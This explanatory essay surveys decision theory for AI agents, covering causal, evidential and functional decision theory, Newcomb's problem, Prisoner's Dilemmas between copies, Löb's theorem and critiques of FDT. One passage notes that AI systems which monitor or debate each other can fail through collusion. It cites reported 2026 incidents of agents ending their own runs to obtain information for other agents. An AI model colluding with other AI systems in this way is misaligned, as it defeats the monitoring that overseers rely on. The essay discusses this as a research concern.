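# Open problems in decision theory for AI agents: functional decision theory, open-source game theory, self-modification and oracles

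## When others can predict, copy, read or rewrite the chooser

Decision theory is the study of what makes a choice rational, given what the chooser believes and wants. Philosophers, economists and statisticians built it with human choosers in mind, and it treats the chooser as someone who examines a situation from outside and then acts on it. An AI agent, a program that picks actions in pursuit of some goal, is often not outside the situation. Its developers can run it beforehand to see what it will do, and they can copy it. Another program may read its source code before dealing with it, and somebody, possibly the agent itself, may rewrite it. Most open problems in decision theory for AI agents start from one of these facts.

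### The textbook model and two ways to complete it

In the textbook model, the chooser picks one act from a list without knowing which of several states the world is in. The act and the state together determine the outcome, and the outcome's utility is a number that measures how much the chooser values it. An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of the state that leads to it. The rational choice is the act with the highest expected utility.

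That leaves open which probabilities to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who decides not to study for an exam because he thinks the effort will be wasted whether he passes or fails. He forgets that studying raises his chance of passing. He has used dominance reasoning, inferring that one act is better than another because it does better in every state. This is sound only if the states are independent of the acts, and the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* requires this independence in any adequate table of states and acts.

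"Independent" can mean two things, however. Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias and gets heads. The result is evidence that the next toss will also come up heads, though it has no influence on the next toss. An act can be evidence about a state in the same way, without affecting it. Evidential decision theory (EDT) counts such evidence. It recommends the act that would be the best news, that is, the act with the highest expected utility conditional on doing it:

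EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) · U(a, s)

Here P(s | a) is the probability of state s given that the agent does a, and the sum runs over all states. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(a → s) · U(a, s)

P(a → s) is the probability that s would hold if the agent were to do a. If the act has no influence on s, this equals P(s), even if the act is evidence about s. Robert Stalnaker proposed the causal formula in a 1972 letter to David Lewis, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper published it in 1978. Judea Pearl's later version starts from a diagram of causes and effects. It removes the arrows that lead into the act, sets the act to a chosen value, and recalculates only what the act affects, directly or indirectly.

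The textbook model assumes that an agent affects the world only through what it does. Two people who carry umbrellas for different reasons, for example, stay equally dry. The assumption holds for most everyday decisions, so the two formulas agree on them. It fails when somebody has predicted the agent's choice or read its code. The way the agent decides then has effects of its own, some of which may occur before it acts.

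### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard case of this kind, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. The agent knows all of this except the forecast.

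| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give the predictor a record of 99% correct forecasts. Treating dollars as utility, EDT then assigns these values:

- One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

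Under EDT, taking only the opaque box is much better than taking both. Under CDT, the agent should take both, because the predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty. If p is the agent's probability that it is full, taking only the opaque box is worth $1,000,000p and taking both is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, which is the dominance argument again. That argument didn't apply to the student because studying affects the exam result, but nothing the agent does now can affect what is in the box. Dominance requires independence under both theories, but causal independence is enough only under CDT.

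Defenders of one-boxing point out that people who take one box mostly leave as millionaires. Causal decision theorists reply that the set-up rewards irrationality, much as an eccentric might pay people for reasoning badly, and that anyone who took one box would have had $1,000 more by taking both. Some of them concede that a rational person who expects to meet the predictor should cultivate a disposition to take one box, since the disposition causes a favourable forecast, but they maintain that the act itself is still irrational. This distinction matters more in practice for an AI system than for a human, because designers choose the system's dispositions.

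EDT also has a problem case, in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. Smoking would be evidence of the lesion, so EDT seems to recommend abstaining, even though abstaining doesn't prevent cancer. EDT's defenders answer that an agent who notices the craving already has this evidence and learns nothing more about the lesion by smoking. How well this answer generalises is disputed.

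With these sums, EDT favours one box as soon as the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%, so the conflict arises even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) argues that a predictor with good but imperfect accuracy could work today from ordinary statistical patterns, and that against such a predictor one should take both boxes. He thinks near-perfect accuracy would require the predictor to simulate the chooser's thoughts. If a simulation of a mind is itself conscious, the chooser cannot tell whether it is the original or the simulation. If it is the simulation, its choice causes the box to be full or empty, so CDT would then recommend one box too.

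The simulation case, which Neal regards as fantastic, is fantastic for humans but routine for software, because simulating a program just means running it. An AI agent that cannot distinguish a trial run from a real one is in roughly the position he describes, and this removes some of the disagreement between the two theories. That disagreement remains when the predictor studies the agent's code or uses any other method that doesn't involve running the agent.

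### The Prisoner's Dilemma, and playing it against a copy

When two agents face each other, each can predict the other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each cell below shows the row player's payoff first, then the column player's.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Defect | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

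The order of the payoffs makes this a Prisoner's Dilemma. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives the order as T > R > P > S, where T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator (here 3), R for mutual cooperation (2), P for mutual defection (0), and S for cooperating against a defector (−1). Since 3 is more than 2 and 0 is more than −1, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing only their own, though both would prefer mutual cooperation.

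Game theorists usually explain cooperation in such situations by repetition, since other players may punish a defection in later rounds. But some encounters happen only once, and for these the classical advice is to defect.

Suppose the opponent is an exact copy of the agent, a deterministic program with the same code and the same inputs. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) works through CDT's reasoning in this case, and the same steps apply to the payoffs above. The two programs run separately, so neither choice causes the other, and CDT uses the same probability p that the copy cooperates when it evaluates each option. Cooperating is worth 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, and defecting is worth 3p. Defecting is always worth 1 more, so both programs defect and each gets 0. But the programs cannot act differently from each other. EDT takes this into account, comparing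 2 for mutual cooperation with 0 for mutual defection, and so recommends cooperating.

Lewis pointed out in 1979 that this is Newcomb's problem in another form. The copy's choice corresponds to the forecast, and a cooperating copy corresponds to a full box. The copy need not be exact, just as the forecast in Newcomb's problem need not be perfectly reliable. Soares and Fallenstein, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), give the example of an agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma with its own programmers, who can predict its move with 90% accuracy. If the programmers make the same move they predict, then with the payoffs above cooperating has a conditional expected value of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.7, against 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 for defecting. EDT favours cooperation whenever the accuracy exceeds two-thirds.

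Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to cooperate with one's copy, and many think it is not. Soares and Fallenstein think the answer depends on what one can change. Someone who can alter only one of the programs after the copying should make it defect, but someone who writes the program before the copying should not write one that defects, because the opponent will run the same program. Functional decision theory, a newer rival of CDT and EDT, builds on the second case. An agent that follows it chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs.

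In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) observe that copying is normal for software, and that different people may well send copies or near-copies of the same agent to act for them. Researchers have begun to ask language models about such cases. The multiple-choice questions in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) include a Prisoner's Dilemma between exact copies.

### Proof, and Löb's theorem

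Two agents that can read each other's code can know a good deal about each other even if they are not alike. Theorists study this in program games, in which each player submits a program that reads the other programs and then acts. If two programs each begin by running the other to find out what it will do, neither ever finishes, so much of the theory uses formal proof instead.

A formal proof system consists of a precise language, a set of axioms, and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by the rules. A statement is provable if some proof ends with it. A program can check proofs mechanically and, given enough time, can search for them mechanically too. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes agents that go through every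 string of text up to some length in alphabetical order and test whether it is a proof of the claim in question.

The usual example of such a system is Peano Arithmetic. Its axioms concern whole numbers, but it can also express claims about programs and proofs, because any text can be encoded as a number. "Some number encodes a proof of A" is therefore a statement of arithmetic, which logicians write as □A and read as "A is provable".

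Everything provable in Peano Arithmetic is true of the natural numbers, but the system cannot prove "if A is provable, then A is true", or □A → A, for every statement A. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that a sufficiently strong proof system proves □A → A only if it also proves A. This result is called Löb's theorem.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives a short proof that uses three properties of provability and Gödel's technique for constructing statements that refer to themselves. First, if the system can prove a statement, it can also prove that the statement is provable. Second, the system can prove that if an implication and its first half are both provable, so is its second half. Third, the system can prove that if a statement is provable, then the fact that it is provable is itself provable. The proof starts by assuming that □A → A is provable.

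1. Construct a statement B equivalent to □B → A. In effect B reads: "if this statement is provable, then A."
2. Reason inside the system, and suppose that B is provable. Then □B → A is provable, since it is equivalent to B. It is also provable that B is provable. Putting the two together, A is provable. So the system proves □B → □A.
3. By assumption the system proves □A → A. Chaining this to the previous step gives □B → A.
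4. But □B → A is equivalent to B, so the system has just proved B.
5. Since B has a proof, □B has one as well. With step 3, this gives A.

If A is a contradiction, □A → A means that the system proves no contradiction. Löb's theorem then implies Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency.

Löb's theorem is both an obstacle and a tool for an agent that acts on proofs. The agent cannot prove by its own methods that whatever it proves is true, which is a problem if it wants to rely on a successor that reasons the same way. (A successor is the agent that exists after a self-modification, or one that another agent has built.) But some claims would become true if certain programs found a proof of them, and the theorem can show that such claims are provable, even though the reasoning looks circular.

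### How the questions became a research programme

MIRI, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, gathered many of these puzzles into one programme. Its technical agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), argued that nobody can trust a method of making decisions until somebody can state what a good decision is. It drew an analogy with chess, which Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 no mere mechanism could play, since no move follows of necessity from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised solution, a search back through the tree of possible moves. No machine could search the whole tree, but designers could use the description to understand what their shortcuts were approximating.

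By this standard, decision theory was unfinished. A deterministic program will take exactly one action, so it is unclear what it means to ask what would happen if it took another. The agenda calls for a theory of logical counterfactuals, which are statements of what would be true if a computation had an output that it does not in fact have. If one program cooperated, its exact copy clearly would too, but Soares and Fallenstein ask about a program that runs the same algorithm in another programming language, or one that does the same thing only 98% of the time. They also list two related problems. The first is logical uncertainty, also called computational uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what an agent knows but that it has not worked out. For example, someone may have the plans of an elaborate machine but not have worked out where a ball will leave it. The second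 is how an agent can trust a successor more intelligent than itself when it cannot work out in advance everything the successor will do.

They chose problems that people could make progress on immediately, that few others were studying, that mattered more for making AI safe than for making it capable, and that nobody could safely hand over to AI systems. The last criterion is contestable for pure mathematics, because a person or a program can check a proof without trusting whoever found it. It is more convincing for choosing a definition of a good decision, because no proof checker can settle that choice.

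Other groups came to the same questions by studying conflict between agents. Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020) set out a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which has since published newer priorities. Clifton expected AI to change how well agents can make credible commitments, modify themselves or create successors, and model one another. He feared that powerful systems might fail to cooperate, with catastrophic results.

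Conitzer and Oesterheld show how AI agents with good intentions can still produce a bad outcome together. Two agents each choose a quality from 0 to 7 for their half of a service, and the service is only as good as the worse half. Each agent values the overall quality, plus a bonus of 4 for having chosen the lower number, or 2 if they tie. At 7 and 7 both score 9, but an agent that drops to 6 scores 10. An agent gains by undercutting a tie at every level above 0, and the only equilibrium is 0 and 0. Their remedies include cooperation between copies and between programs that read each other's code. They also rightly complain that the philosophical literature gives little guidance on building a learning system that follows EDT.

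The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) now lists several of these problems in a call for alignment research, where the worry is that AI systems will cooperate with one another. Some safety proposals have AI systems monitor or debate one another, and these proposals fail if the systems collude. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* therefore covers how visible agents should be to one another and what it would take for two models to count as independent. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports of real cases, the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which AI agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others. Collusion is mathematically the same as cooperation, and the two differ only in how they affect the observer's interests.

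UK AISI also asks what to reward when reporting the probability of an event changes that probability. This problem arises for an oracle AI, a system built only to answer questions or make predictions. A reflective oracle is a largely unrelated concept, an idealised device that answers questions about what programs will output when they can use the same device.

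## Functional decision theory and its disputed verdicts

CDT agents miss out on a million dollars in Newcomb's problem, and EDT agents seem to give up a harmless pleasure in the smoking lesion case. An agent that switched between the two theories could do better than one that always used the same theory, but it would need a reason for switching. Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT) as a single rule that gets the better result in both cases. In other cases, FDT recommends acts that many philosophers find absurd, and the dispute over these acts has become a dispute about what a decision theory is for.

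### The definition

FDT treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function that takes an agent's beliefs and goals and returns an action. Several physical systems can compute the same function. Two working calculators will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither influences the other. Yudkowsky and Soares say that systems computing the same function "subjunctively depend" on it. A copy of an agent subjunctively depends on the agent's decision function, and so does a predictor using an accurate model of the agent.

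Subjunctive dependence is broader than causal dependence. A scribe in Paris who writes down what a calculator shows depends on it causally. Yudkowsky and Soares also count this as subjunctive dependence, because she would have written something else if it had shown something else. Correlation alone does not qualify, however. If the calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

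The formula is:

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax_a E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

The agent has a probability distribution P, a diagram G of what depends on what, and observations x. V is utility, E is expected value, and argmax picks the action a with the highest expected utility. "Do" marks the variable that the agent sets, as in Pearl's version of CDT. The FDT inside the brackets is a variable in the agent's model that stands for the output of its decision procedure. The agent can reason about this variable without knowing its value. This self-reference is not a problem, because a theorem of Stephen Kleene's shows how to build a program that contains an accurate description of itself.

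In the same notation, CDT is:

CDT(P, G, x) = argmax_a E[V | do(Act = a), Obs = x]

A CDT agent sets only its physical act, whereas an FDT agent sets the output of its function, and with it what every copy does and what every accurate predictor predicts. After observing x, a CDT agent also updates its probabilities and stops considering the worlds that x rules out, while an FDT agent keeps its earlier probabilities and uses x only to identify which output it is setting, the one its function returns on seeing x. Most of FDT's disputed verdicts come from this treatment of observations. FDT shares it with updateless decision theory (UDT), the rule of choosing the response one would have wanted to commit to beforehand.

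However, someone has to supply the diagram. In the standard cases, the arrows are simple enough to draw by hand. Pearl showed how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but nobody has an equivalent method for logical arrows, or an agreed theory of logical counterfactuals. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

### Where the three theories disagree

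In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's model of the agent computes the agent's decision function. Setting the function's output therefore changes the forecast as well as the act, without anything having to travel back in time. The expected values are the same as under EDT, and FDT recommends taking only the opaque box. An FDT agent may be almost sure that this box is full, since it knows what FDT recommends, but it still leaves the extra $1,000. To evaluate taking both boxes, it has to suppose that its function returns "both boxes", and on that supposition the opaque box is probably empty.

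The same reasoning applies to a Prisoner's Dilemma between an agent and its copy. Both run the same decision function, so setting its output fixes both moves, and FDT recommends cooperating, as EDT does.

FDT and EDT disagree about the smoking lesion. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, 99% of people with the lesion get a fatal cancer, compared with 1% of everyone else. Smoking is worth $1,000 and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. If smoking is a sure sign of the lesion, EDT's expected-utility calculation is the same as in Newcomb's problem and favours abstaining. CDT recommends smoking because the act has no effect on the cancer. FDT also recommends smoking, because the lesion does not model anyone's reasoning, so changing the output of the agent's decision function does not change the chance of cancer.

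Yudkowsky had earlier argued that a predictor and a lesion are different. A CDT agent would accept a binding promise to take one box if the promise took effect before the prediction, but it would decline a binding promise not to smoke, since that promise would not affect the lesion.

Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless think the smoking case is badly constructed, and advise philosophers to drop it. The agent has to be unsure of its own desires, and in a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke, so smoking could not be evidence of anything. They prefer a case about a letter. A homeowner has heard a rumour of termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor, who knows whether the rumour is true, writes to her if and only if either there are no termites and she will pay him $1,000 on receiving the letter, or there are termites and she will not pay. The letter explains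 all this.

Once the letter has arrived, paying would be proof that the house is sound, so EDT recommends paying. But paying has no effect on whether the house has termites. If the probability of termites is p, a homeowner who pays whenever such a letter comes loses $1,000,000p + $1,000(1 − p) on average, while one who never pays loses $1,000,000p. CDT and FDT both recommend refusing. The usual defence of EDT, that the agent's cravings already provide the evidence its choice would give, does not help here.

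FDT differs from both CDT and EDT in Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and will take her to the city if she agrees to pay $1,000 on arrival. Nobody can enforce the agreement, but the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. Dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000. Once in the city, a CDT agent gains nothing by paying. An EDT agent already knows that she is safe, so learning that she had paid would only be bad news. Both can foresee in the desert that they won't pay, so neither can sincerely promise to, and the driver usually leaves them there.

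An FDT agent in the city still compares the outputs of her function across all the cases. If it returns "pay", the driver believes her 99% of the time, and her expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. If it returns "refuse", her expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, so she pays. With these stakes, she would pay even if the driver were only slightly better than a coin toss at spotting lies.

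Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes has the same structure. The predictor puts $1 million in one box if she expects the agent, on seeing both boxes full, to leave the $1,000 in the other. An FDT agent does leave it. Some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares see no difference between the cases that could justify this, and suspect that people pay the driver because refusing would feel like betraying someone who saved their life.

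Death in Damascus poses a different problem for CDT, whose recommendation changes with what the agent expects to do. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. Death's appointment book, based on perfect predictions, lists where each person will be. The man can stay, or flee to Aleppo at a cost of $1,000, and he values survival at $1,000,000. EDT and FDT recommend staying, since he will die either way and staying saves the $1,000. CDT treats Death's location as independent of the man's choice. If he expects to stay, he therefore expects Death in Damascus and prefers Aleppo, but if he expects to flee, he expects Death in Aleppo and prefers Damascus.

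Let q be his probability that Death will be in Damascus. Staying is worth $1,000,000(1 − q) and fleeing is worth $1,000,000q − $1,000. These are equal at q = 0.5005. The causal decision theorist James Joyce recommends deliberating until one reaches this balance, where each option looks worth $499,500 even though the man knows he is going to die. Yudkowsky and Soares then offer him, for $1, a random coin that even Death cannot predict. Letting the coin decide would give him a real 50% chance of survival. Under CDT, this is also worth $499,500, so he won't pay the $1.

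| Case | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with a copy | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Abstain (disputed) | Smoke |
| Termite letter | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| Death in Damascus | No stable choice | Stay | Stay |

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presents FDT as a solution to the counterexamples facing both older theories. It also adds new counterexamples, including one in which causal dominance reasoning rules out the best act. Causal decision theorists mostly deny that such cases count against their theory. Gibbard and Harper held that whichever city the man in the Damascus case chooses, he would have lived had he chosen the other.

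### The bomb, the blackmailer and the father

An agent who pays the driver has at least got her lift. FDT also tells an agent to act on a disposition to her own detriment in the rare cases where it has brought her no benefit, and its critics have focused on these cases.

The philosopher William MacAskill describes the best-known case in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). An agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking the right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box contains a bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn slowly to death. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and planted the bomb only if the simulation chose Right. She left a note saying she had predicted Right, and she errs only once in a trillion trillion times. The agent is alone in the universe and will never face another predictor. CDT and EDT recommend Right, but FDT recommends Left.

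An agent whose function returns "Right" loses $100. One whose function returns "Left" almost always finds the left-hand box empty and loses nothing, but burns to death with probability 10⁻²⁴. FDT therefore favors Left unless burning to death is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars. MacAskill objects that the agent can see the bomb. He proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which someone who is certain what each act will bring should choose the act that brings the most. He thinks any plausible decision theory should respect this principle, which FDT violates.

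Abram Demski, then a researcher at MIRI, replied that one should judge a choice by the probabilities that define the problem. The bomb case assumes some process that puts agents in front of boxes, and in almost every run of that process, an agent who would take Left finds no bomb. MacAskill answered that an agent judging by its prior would keep ordering the avocado sandwich it had expected to like, even after tasting both kinds and finding that it prefers hummus. Demski responded that the prior is for judging whole policies, and "order whichever tastes better" does better than "always order avocado" on any sensible prior. In ordinary cases like this one, picking the best policy by one's prior gives the same result as updating on the evidence. The bomb case is different because how the agent would respond to seeing the bomb affects whether it sees one. Demski accepts that the agent should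 take Left even when it sees the bomb, a verdict MacAskill finds incredible.

The case also depends on what the simulated agent saw. If it saw no bomb, an agent who does see one can infer that the predictor has made a mistake, and even UDT recommends Right. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (July 2026) avoids this problem by having the predictor ask what the agent would do on seeing the bomb. It then offers a new defense of taking Left. Everyone agrees that, before meeting a reliable blackmailer, it is good to commit to not paying. A person could therefore commit today to doing whatever they would have wanted to be committed to doing, and would then act as FDT recommends. Taking Left could then be an irrational choice that the person is nonetheless committed to making.

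This is easier to accept than the claim that burning to death is rational, but it covers fewer cases. A commitment made today cannot influence a prediction made yesterday unless the predictor foresaw the commitment. According to the essay, this limit hardly matters for humans, because nobody has been modelling them closely enough. It could matter for software that somebody has already tested.

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, describes a blackmailer who is extremely good, though not perfect, at predicting who will pay. She demands $1 to keep quiet about something that would ruin her victim, who is certain never to be in such a position again. Schwarz thinks refusing to pay would be insane. Under FDT, the victim should refuse because people who refuse seldom receive such threats, but Schwarz asks how this is relevant to someone who has just received one.

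FDT recommends refusing blackmail only if the blackmailer threatens people who would refuse rarely enough. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a demand for $1,000 backed by a threat of $1,000,000 in damage. Someone who would pay always receives the threat and loses $1,000. Someone who would refuse receives it only when the blackmailer errs. If that happens 0.09% of the time, the average loss is $900 and FDT recommends refusing. At 0.11%, the loss is $1,100 and it recommends paying. By the same calculation, if ruin costs $1,000,000, FDT recommends paying the $1 in Schwarz's example unless the blackmailer errs less than once in a million times.

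In a reply on Schwarz's blog, a defender of FDT pointed out that FDT agents rarely enter the situation in which CDT agents do better. Schwarz conceded that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. But he preferred to judge the theories by their results over a wide range of problems, however the agent came to face them, and admitted that he could not prove this was the right test.

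In Schwarz's other case, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. FDT recommends having children, because if it recommended against it, the man would probably never have been born. The same defender replied that if every ancestor reasoned identically, the story could never have begun, and that if the link is only probable, FDT still makes existence more likely. Schwarz could see no statistical sense in which FDT agents do better here. Among people who exist, those without children are happier, so FDT agents do better only if people who were never born count as having lost something.

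This case is harder for FDT than the blackmail case. No trait of the son's could have affected his father, so even an engineer designing the son to have a good life would have no reason to give him FDT.

*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, an essay of June 2026, adds a case in which a predictor puts everyone to sleep. He simulates each person with 99.9% accuracy and wakes only those he predicts will, thirty years later, painfully cut off a leg for no benefit. FDT tells someone who has been awake for thirty years to cut off the leg. Unlike the person in front of the bomb, this person has already had the benefit, as the hitchhiker has. Anyone who would pay the driver but keep the leg needs to explain the difference. The essay, which leans towards CDT, avoids this problem because it holds that neither sacrifice is rational when it is made.

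Some defenders add that the agent cannot know whether it is the original or the predictor's simulation, so it might be deciding on the original's behalf. The essay's first answer is that one can stipulate an unconscious simulation, so an agent that knows it is conscious also knows it is not the simulation. But then the agent has information that the simulation lacks, which makes the simulation a less reliable guide to what the agent will do. The essay's better answer is that a purely selfish simulation would have no reason to care what happens to the original. Defenders accept that FDT suits agents who care about the world outside the simulation.

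### Which predictors count

All these cases assume a predictor who models the agent's reasoning, but MacAskill points out that most ways of predicting people don't involve this. For example, Scots might tend to take one box and the English two, and the predictor might know only where the agent comes from. FDT then seems to treat the prediction as merely correlated with the choice, like the lesion, and to recommend taking both boxes. Demski suggested accepting this result. MacAskill thought that would make FDT much less appealing, because the case for taking one box doesn't seem to depend on how the predictor works.

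MacAskill also imagines changing a lesion step by step into a predictor. At some point a tiny physical change would have to switch FDT's advice from two boxes to one. He adds that there may be no fact about whether two systems compute the same function. His example is a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and no sign wherever the ordinary one shows a minus. If the sign has its usual meaning, the two calculators compute different functions. If it means "positive" in that country, they compute the same function and differ only in notation. MacAskill concludes that the answer depends on an arbitrary choice of interpretation, and so FDT's advice does too.

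Defenders reply that the notation doesn't matter, because someone who knows what the first calculator shows can infer what the second will show, and an agent can use the same kind of inference to find everything that depends on its decision. This works for the calculators, but the 2026 essay explains why it is not a complete answer. If "depends on" just means "can be inferred from", FDT becomes a form of EDT and recommends not smoking. Restricting the inferences to other algorithms does not solve the problem. Suppose a program scans people for the lesion and harms the health of those who have it. An agent's decision to smoke is now evidence about an algorithm's output, but abstaining still would not help the agent.

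This matters for near-copies, later versions of the same model, and predictors that have learned from an agent's past behaviour, but it causes no difficulty when the predictor runs the agent's exact code.

### Acts, dispositions and designs

MacAskill suspects that the two sides are answering different questions. CDT and EDT are standards for which act is right, but when Yudkowsky and Soares report that FDT agents get more utility, he takes them to be recommending a procedure for making decisions. An aim can differ from the best procedure for achieving it. The aim in chess is checkmate, for example, but a player who wants to win follows rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early. CDT can evaluate procedures as well as acts. On the view MacAskill calls global CDT, defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma can be the right act even though a cooperator is the right kind of person to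 be, for instance because other people can recognise cooperators and prefer to deal with them.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject this division. They use the word "rational" only for procedures that the best theory of choice endorses, and they object that followers of CDT would rewrite themselves to stop using it in future dilemmas. They say that everyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, and that it would be strange to have to hide the correct theory from her for her own good. MacAskill answers that his hopes for his daughter would depend on the world she lives in. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would hope she followed something else. He adds that no human could do the calculations that any of the three theories requires from moment to moment, and that the best procedure to program into an AI would be far messier than all of them.

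The 2026 essay takes the strictest view, that decision theory concerns what is wise at the moment of choice and has nothing to do with how to program an AI. Defenders of FDT object that this wins the argument by definition. For someone building an agent that others will simulate, though, the programming question is the practical one, and the two sides disagree about it less than their tone suggests. The critics accept that an agent can benefit from being the sort that refuses blackmail. Schwarz would keep CDT and change the agent's goals, so that it cares about its copy's payoff as much as its own and is too proud to give in to a blackmailer. Such an agent cooperates with its copy and refuses blackmail, but it still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The drawback is that the new goals affect everything the agent does, so a proud agent would accept ruin rather than give in even to a blackmailer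 who could not predict anyone.

### Whether ending up richer is a fair test

Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT mainly on the grounds that agents who follow it end up with more utility. They grant that anyone can rig a problem against a theory. For example, a predictor might reward only people who always choose the option that comes first in the alphabet, but this would not be a reason to make decisions alphabetically. So they limit the claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem at hand. They argue that Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor responds to the agent's choice, regardless of how the agent reached it. They know of no fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory.

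They also admit that they cannot define fairness formally. Suppose somebody punishes anyone who acts as a certain FDT agent would. The rule refers only to behaviour, yet the FDT agent always loses and a CDT agent might not. Schwarz questions what "depends" means. If it means evidential dependence, EDT often does best. If it means causal dependence, Newcomb's problem is itself unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box. FDT does best when its own notion of dependence determines which problems count as fair.

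Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that both camps declare winners without saying how they measure success, and names Joyce as well as Levinstein and Soares. He proposes asking which theory a policy-maker should impose on a whole population to make average utility as high as possible. In Newcomb's problem, imposing a theory determines which boxes people take, and it may also change what the predictor expects. Let x be the small sum, z the large one, and Δ the amount by which imposing CDT instead of EDT raises the probability that the predictor expects people to take both boxes. CDT does better if

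Δ < x / z

With $1,000 and $1,000,000 in the boxes, the threshold for Δ is 0.001. If the predictor uses only traits that the imposed theory cannot change, such as age and sex, Δ is zero and CDT does better. If the prediction always matches the choice the imposed theory recommends, Δ is 1 and EDT does better.

Sjölander's calculation assumes that agents have accurate beliefs and that theories recommending the same act lead to the same prediction. On those assumptions, FDT should do well. It recommends taking both boxes against a predictor who goes by birthplace and one box against a predictor who runs the agent's code, and these would be the more profitable choices if its diagram was right. MacAskill's example of the Scots then seems less damaging to FDT. But a policy-maker choosing a theory for others is in the position of a designer, so a causal decision theorist could accept the whole result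 and still say that each individual who takes one box is giving up $1,000.

Neal shows how cooperators can be richer even when cooperating is unwise. In his example, pairs of embezzlers face a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the pairs form at random, cooperators end up $1,000 poorer than defectors on average. If the embezzlers come from groups with different rates of cooperation, and pair up within their groups, cooperators may end up richer, because they are more likely than defectors to come from cooperative groups. But nobody gets into a cooperative group by cooperating, so Neal recommends defecting. FDT would also recommend defecting if the members of a group merely resembled one another, but would recommend cooperating if they all ran the same program.

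Simulated contests run into the same difficulty. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) has FDT compete directly against other theories, and also argues that it performs well in more classical games. The result of any such contest depends on which games the designer includes and how often. Schwarz thinks that situations like blackmail and the Prisoner's Dilemma are common in a world like ours, and that Newcomb's problem almost never occurs.

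### Who accepts it

MacAskill wrote in 2019 that many people in the rationality community, the network around the forum LessWrong, took FDT very seriously but that academic decision theorists did not. According to the 2026 essay, no academic decision theorists accept it. Its author had counted Levinstein, who co-wrote a paper on FDT, as the one exception until he learned that Levinstein does not accept it. Defenders object that this count leaves out philosophers at AI companies and independent research organisations. They say that a significant share of these philosophers accept some version of FDT, but neither side cites a survey.

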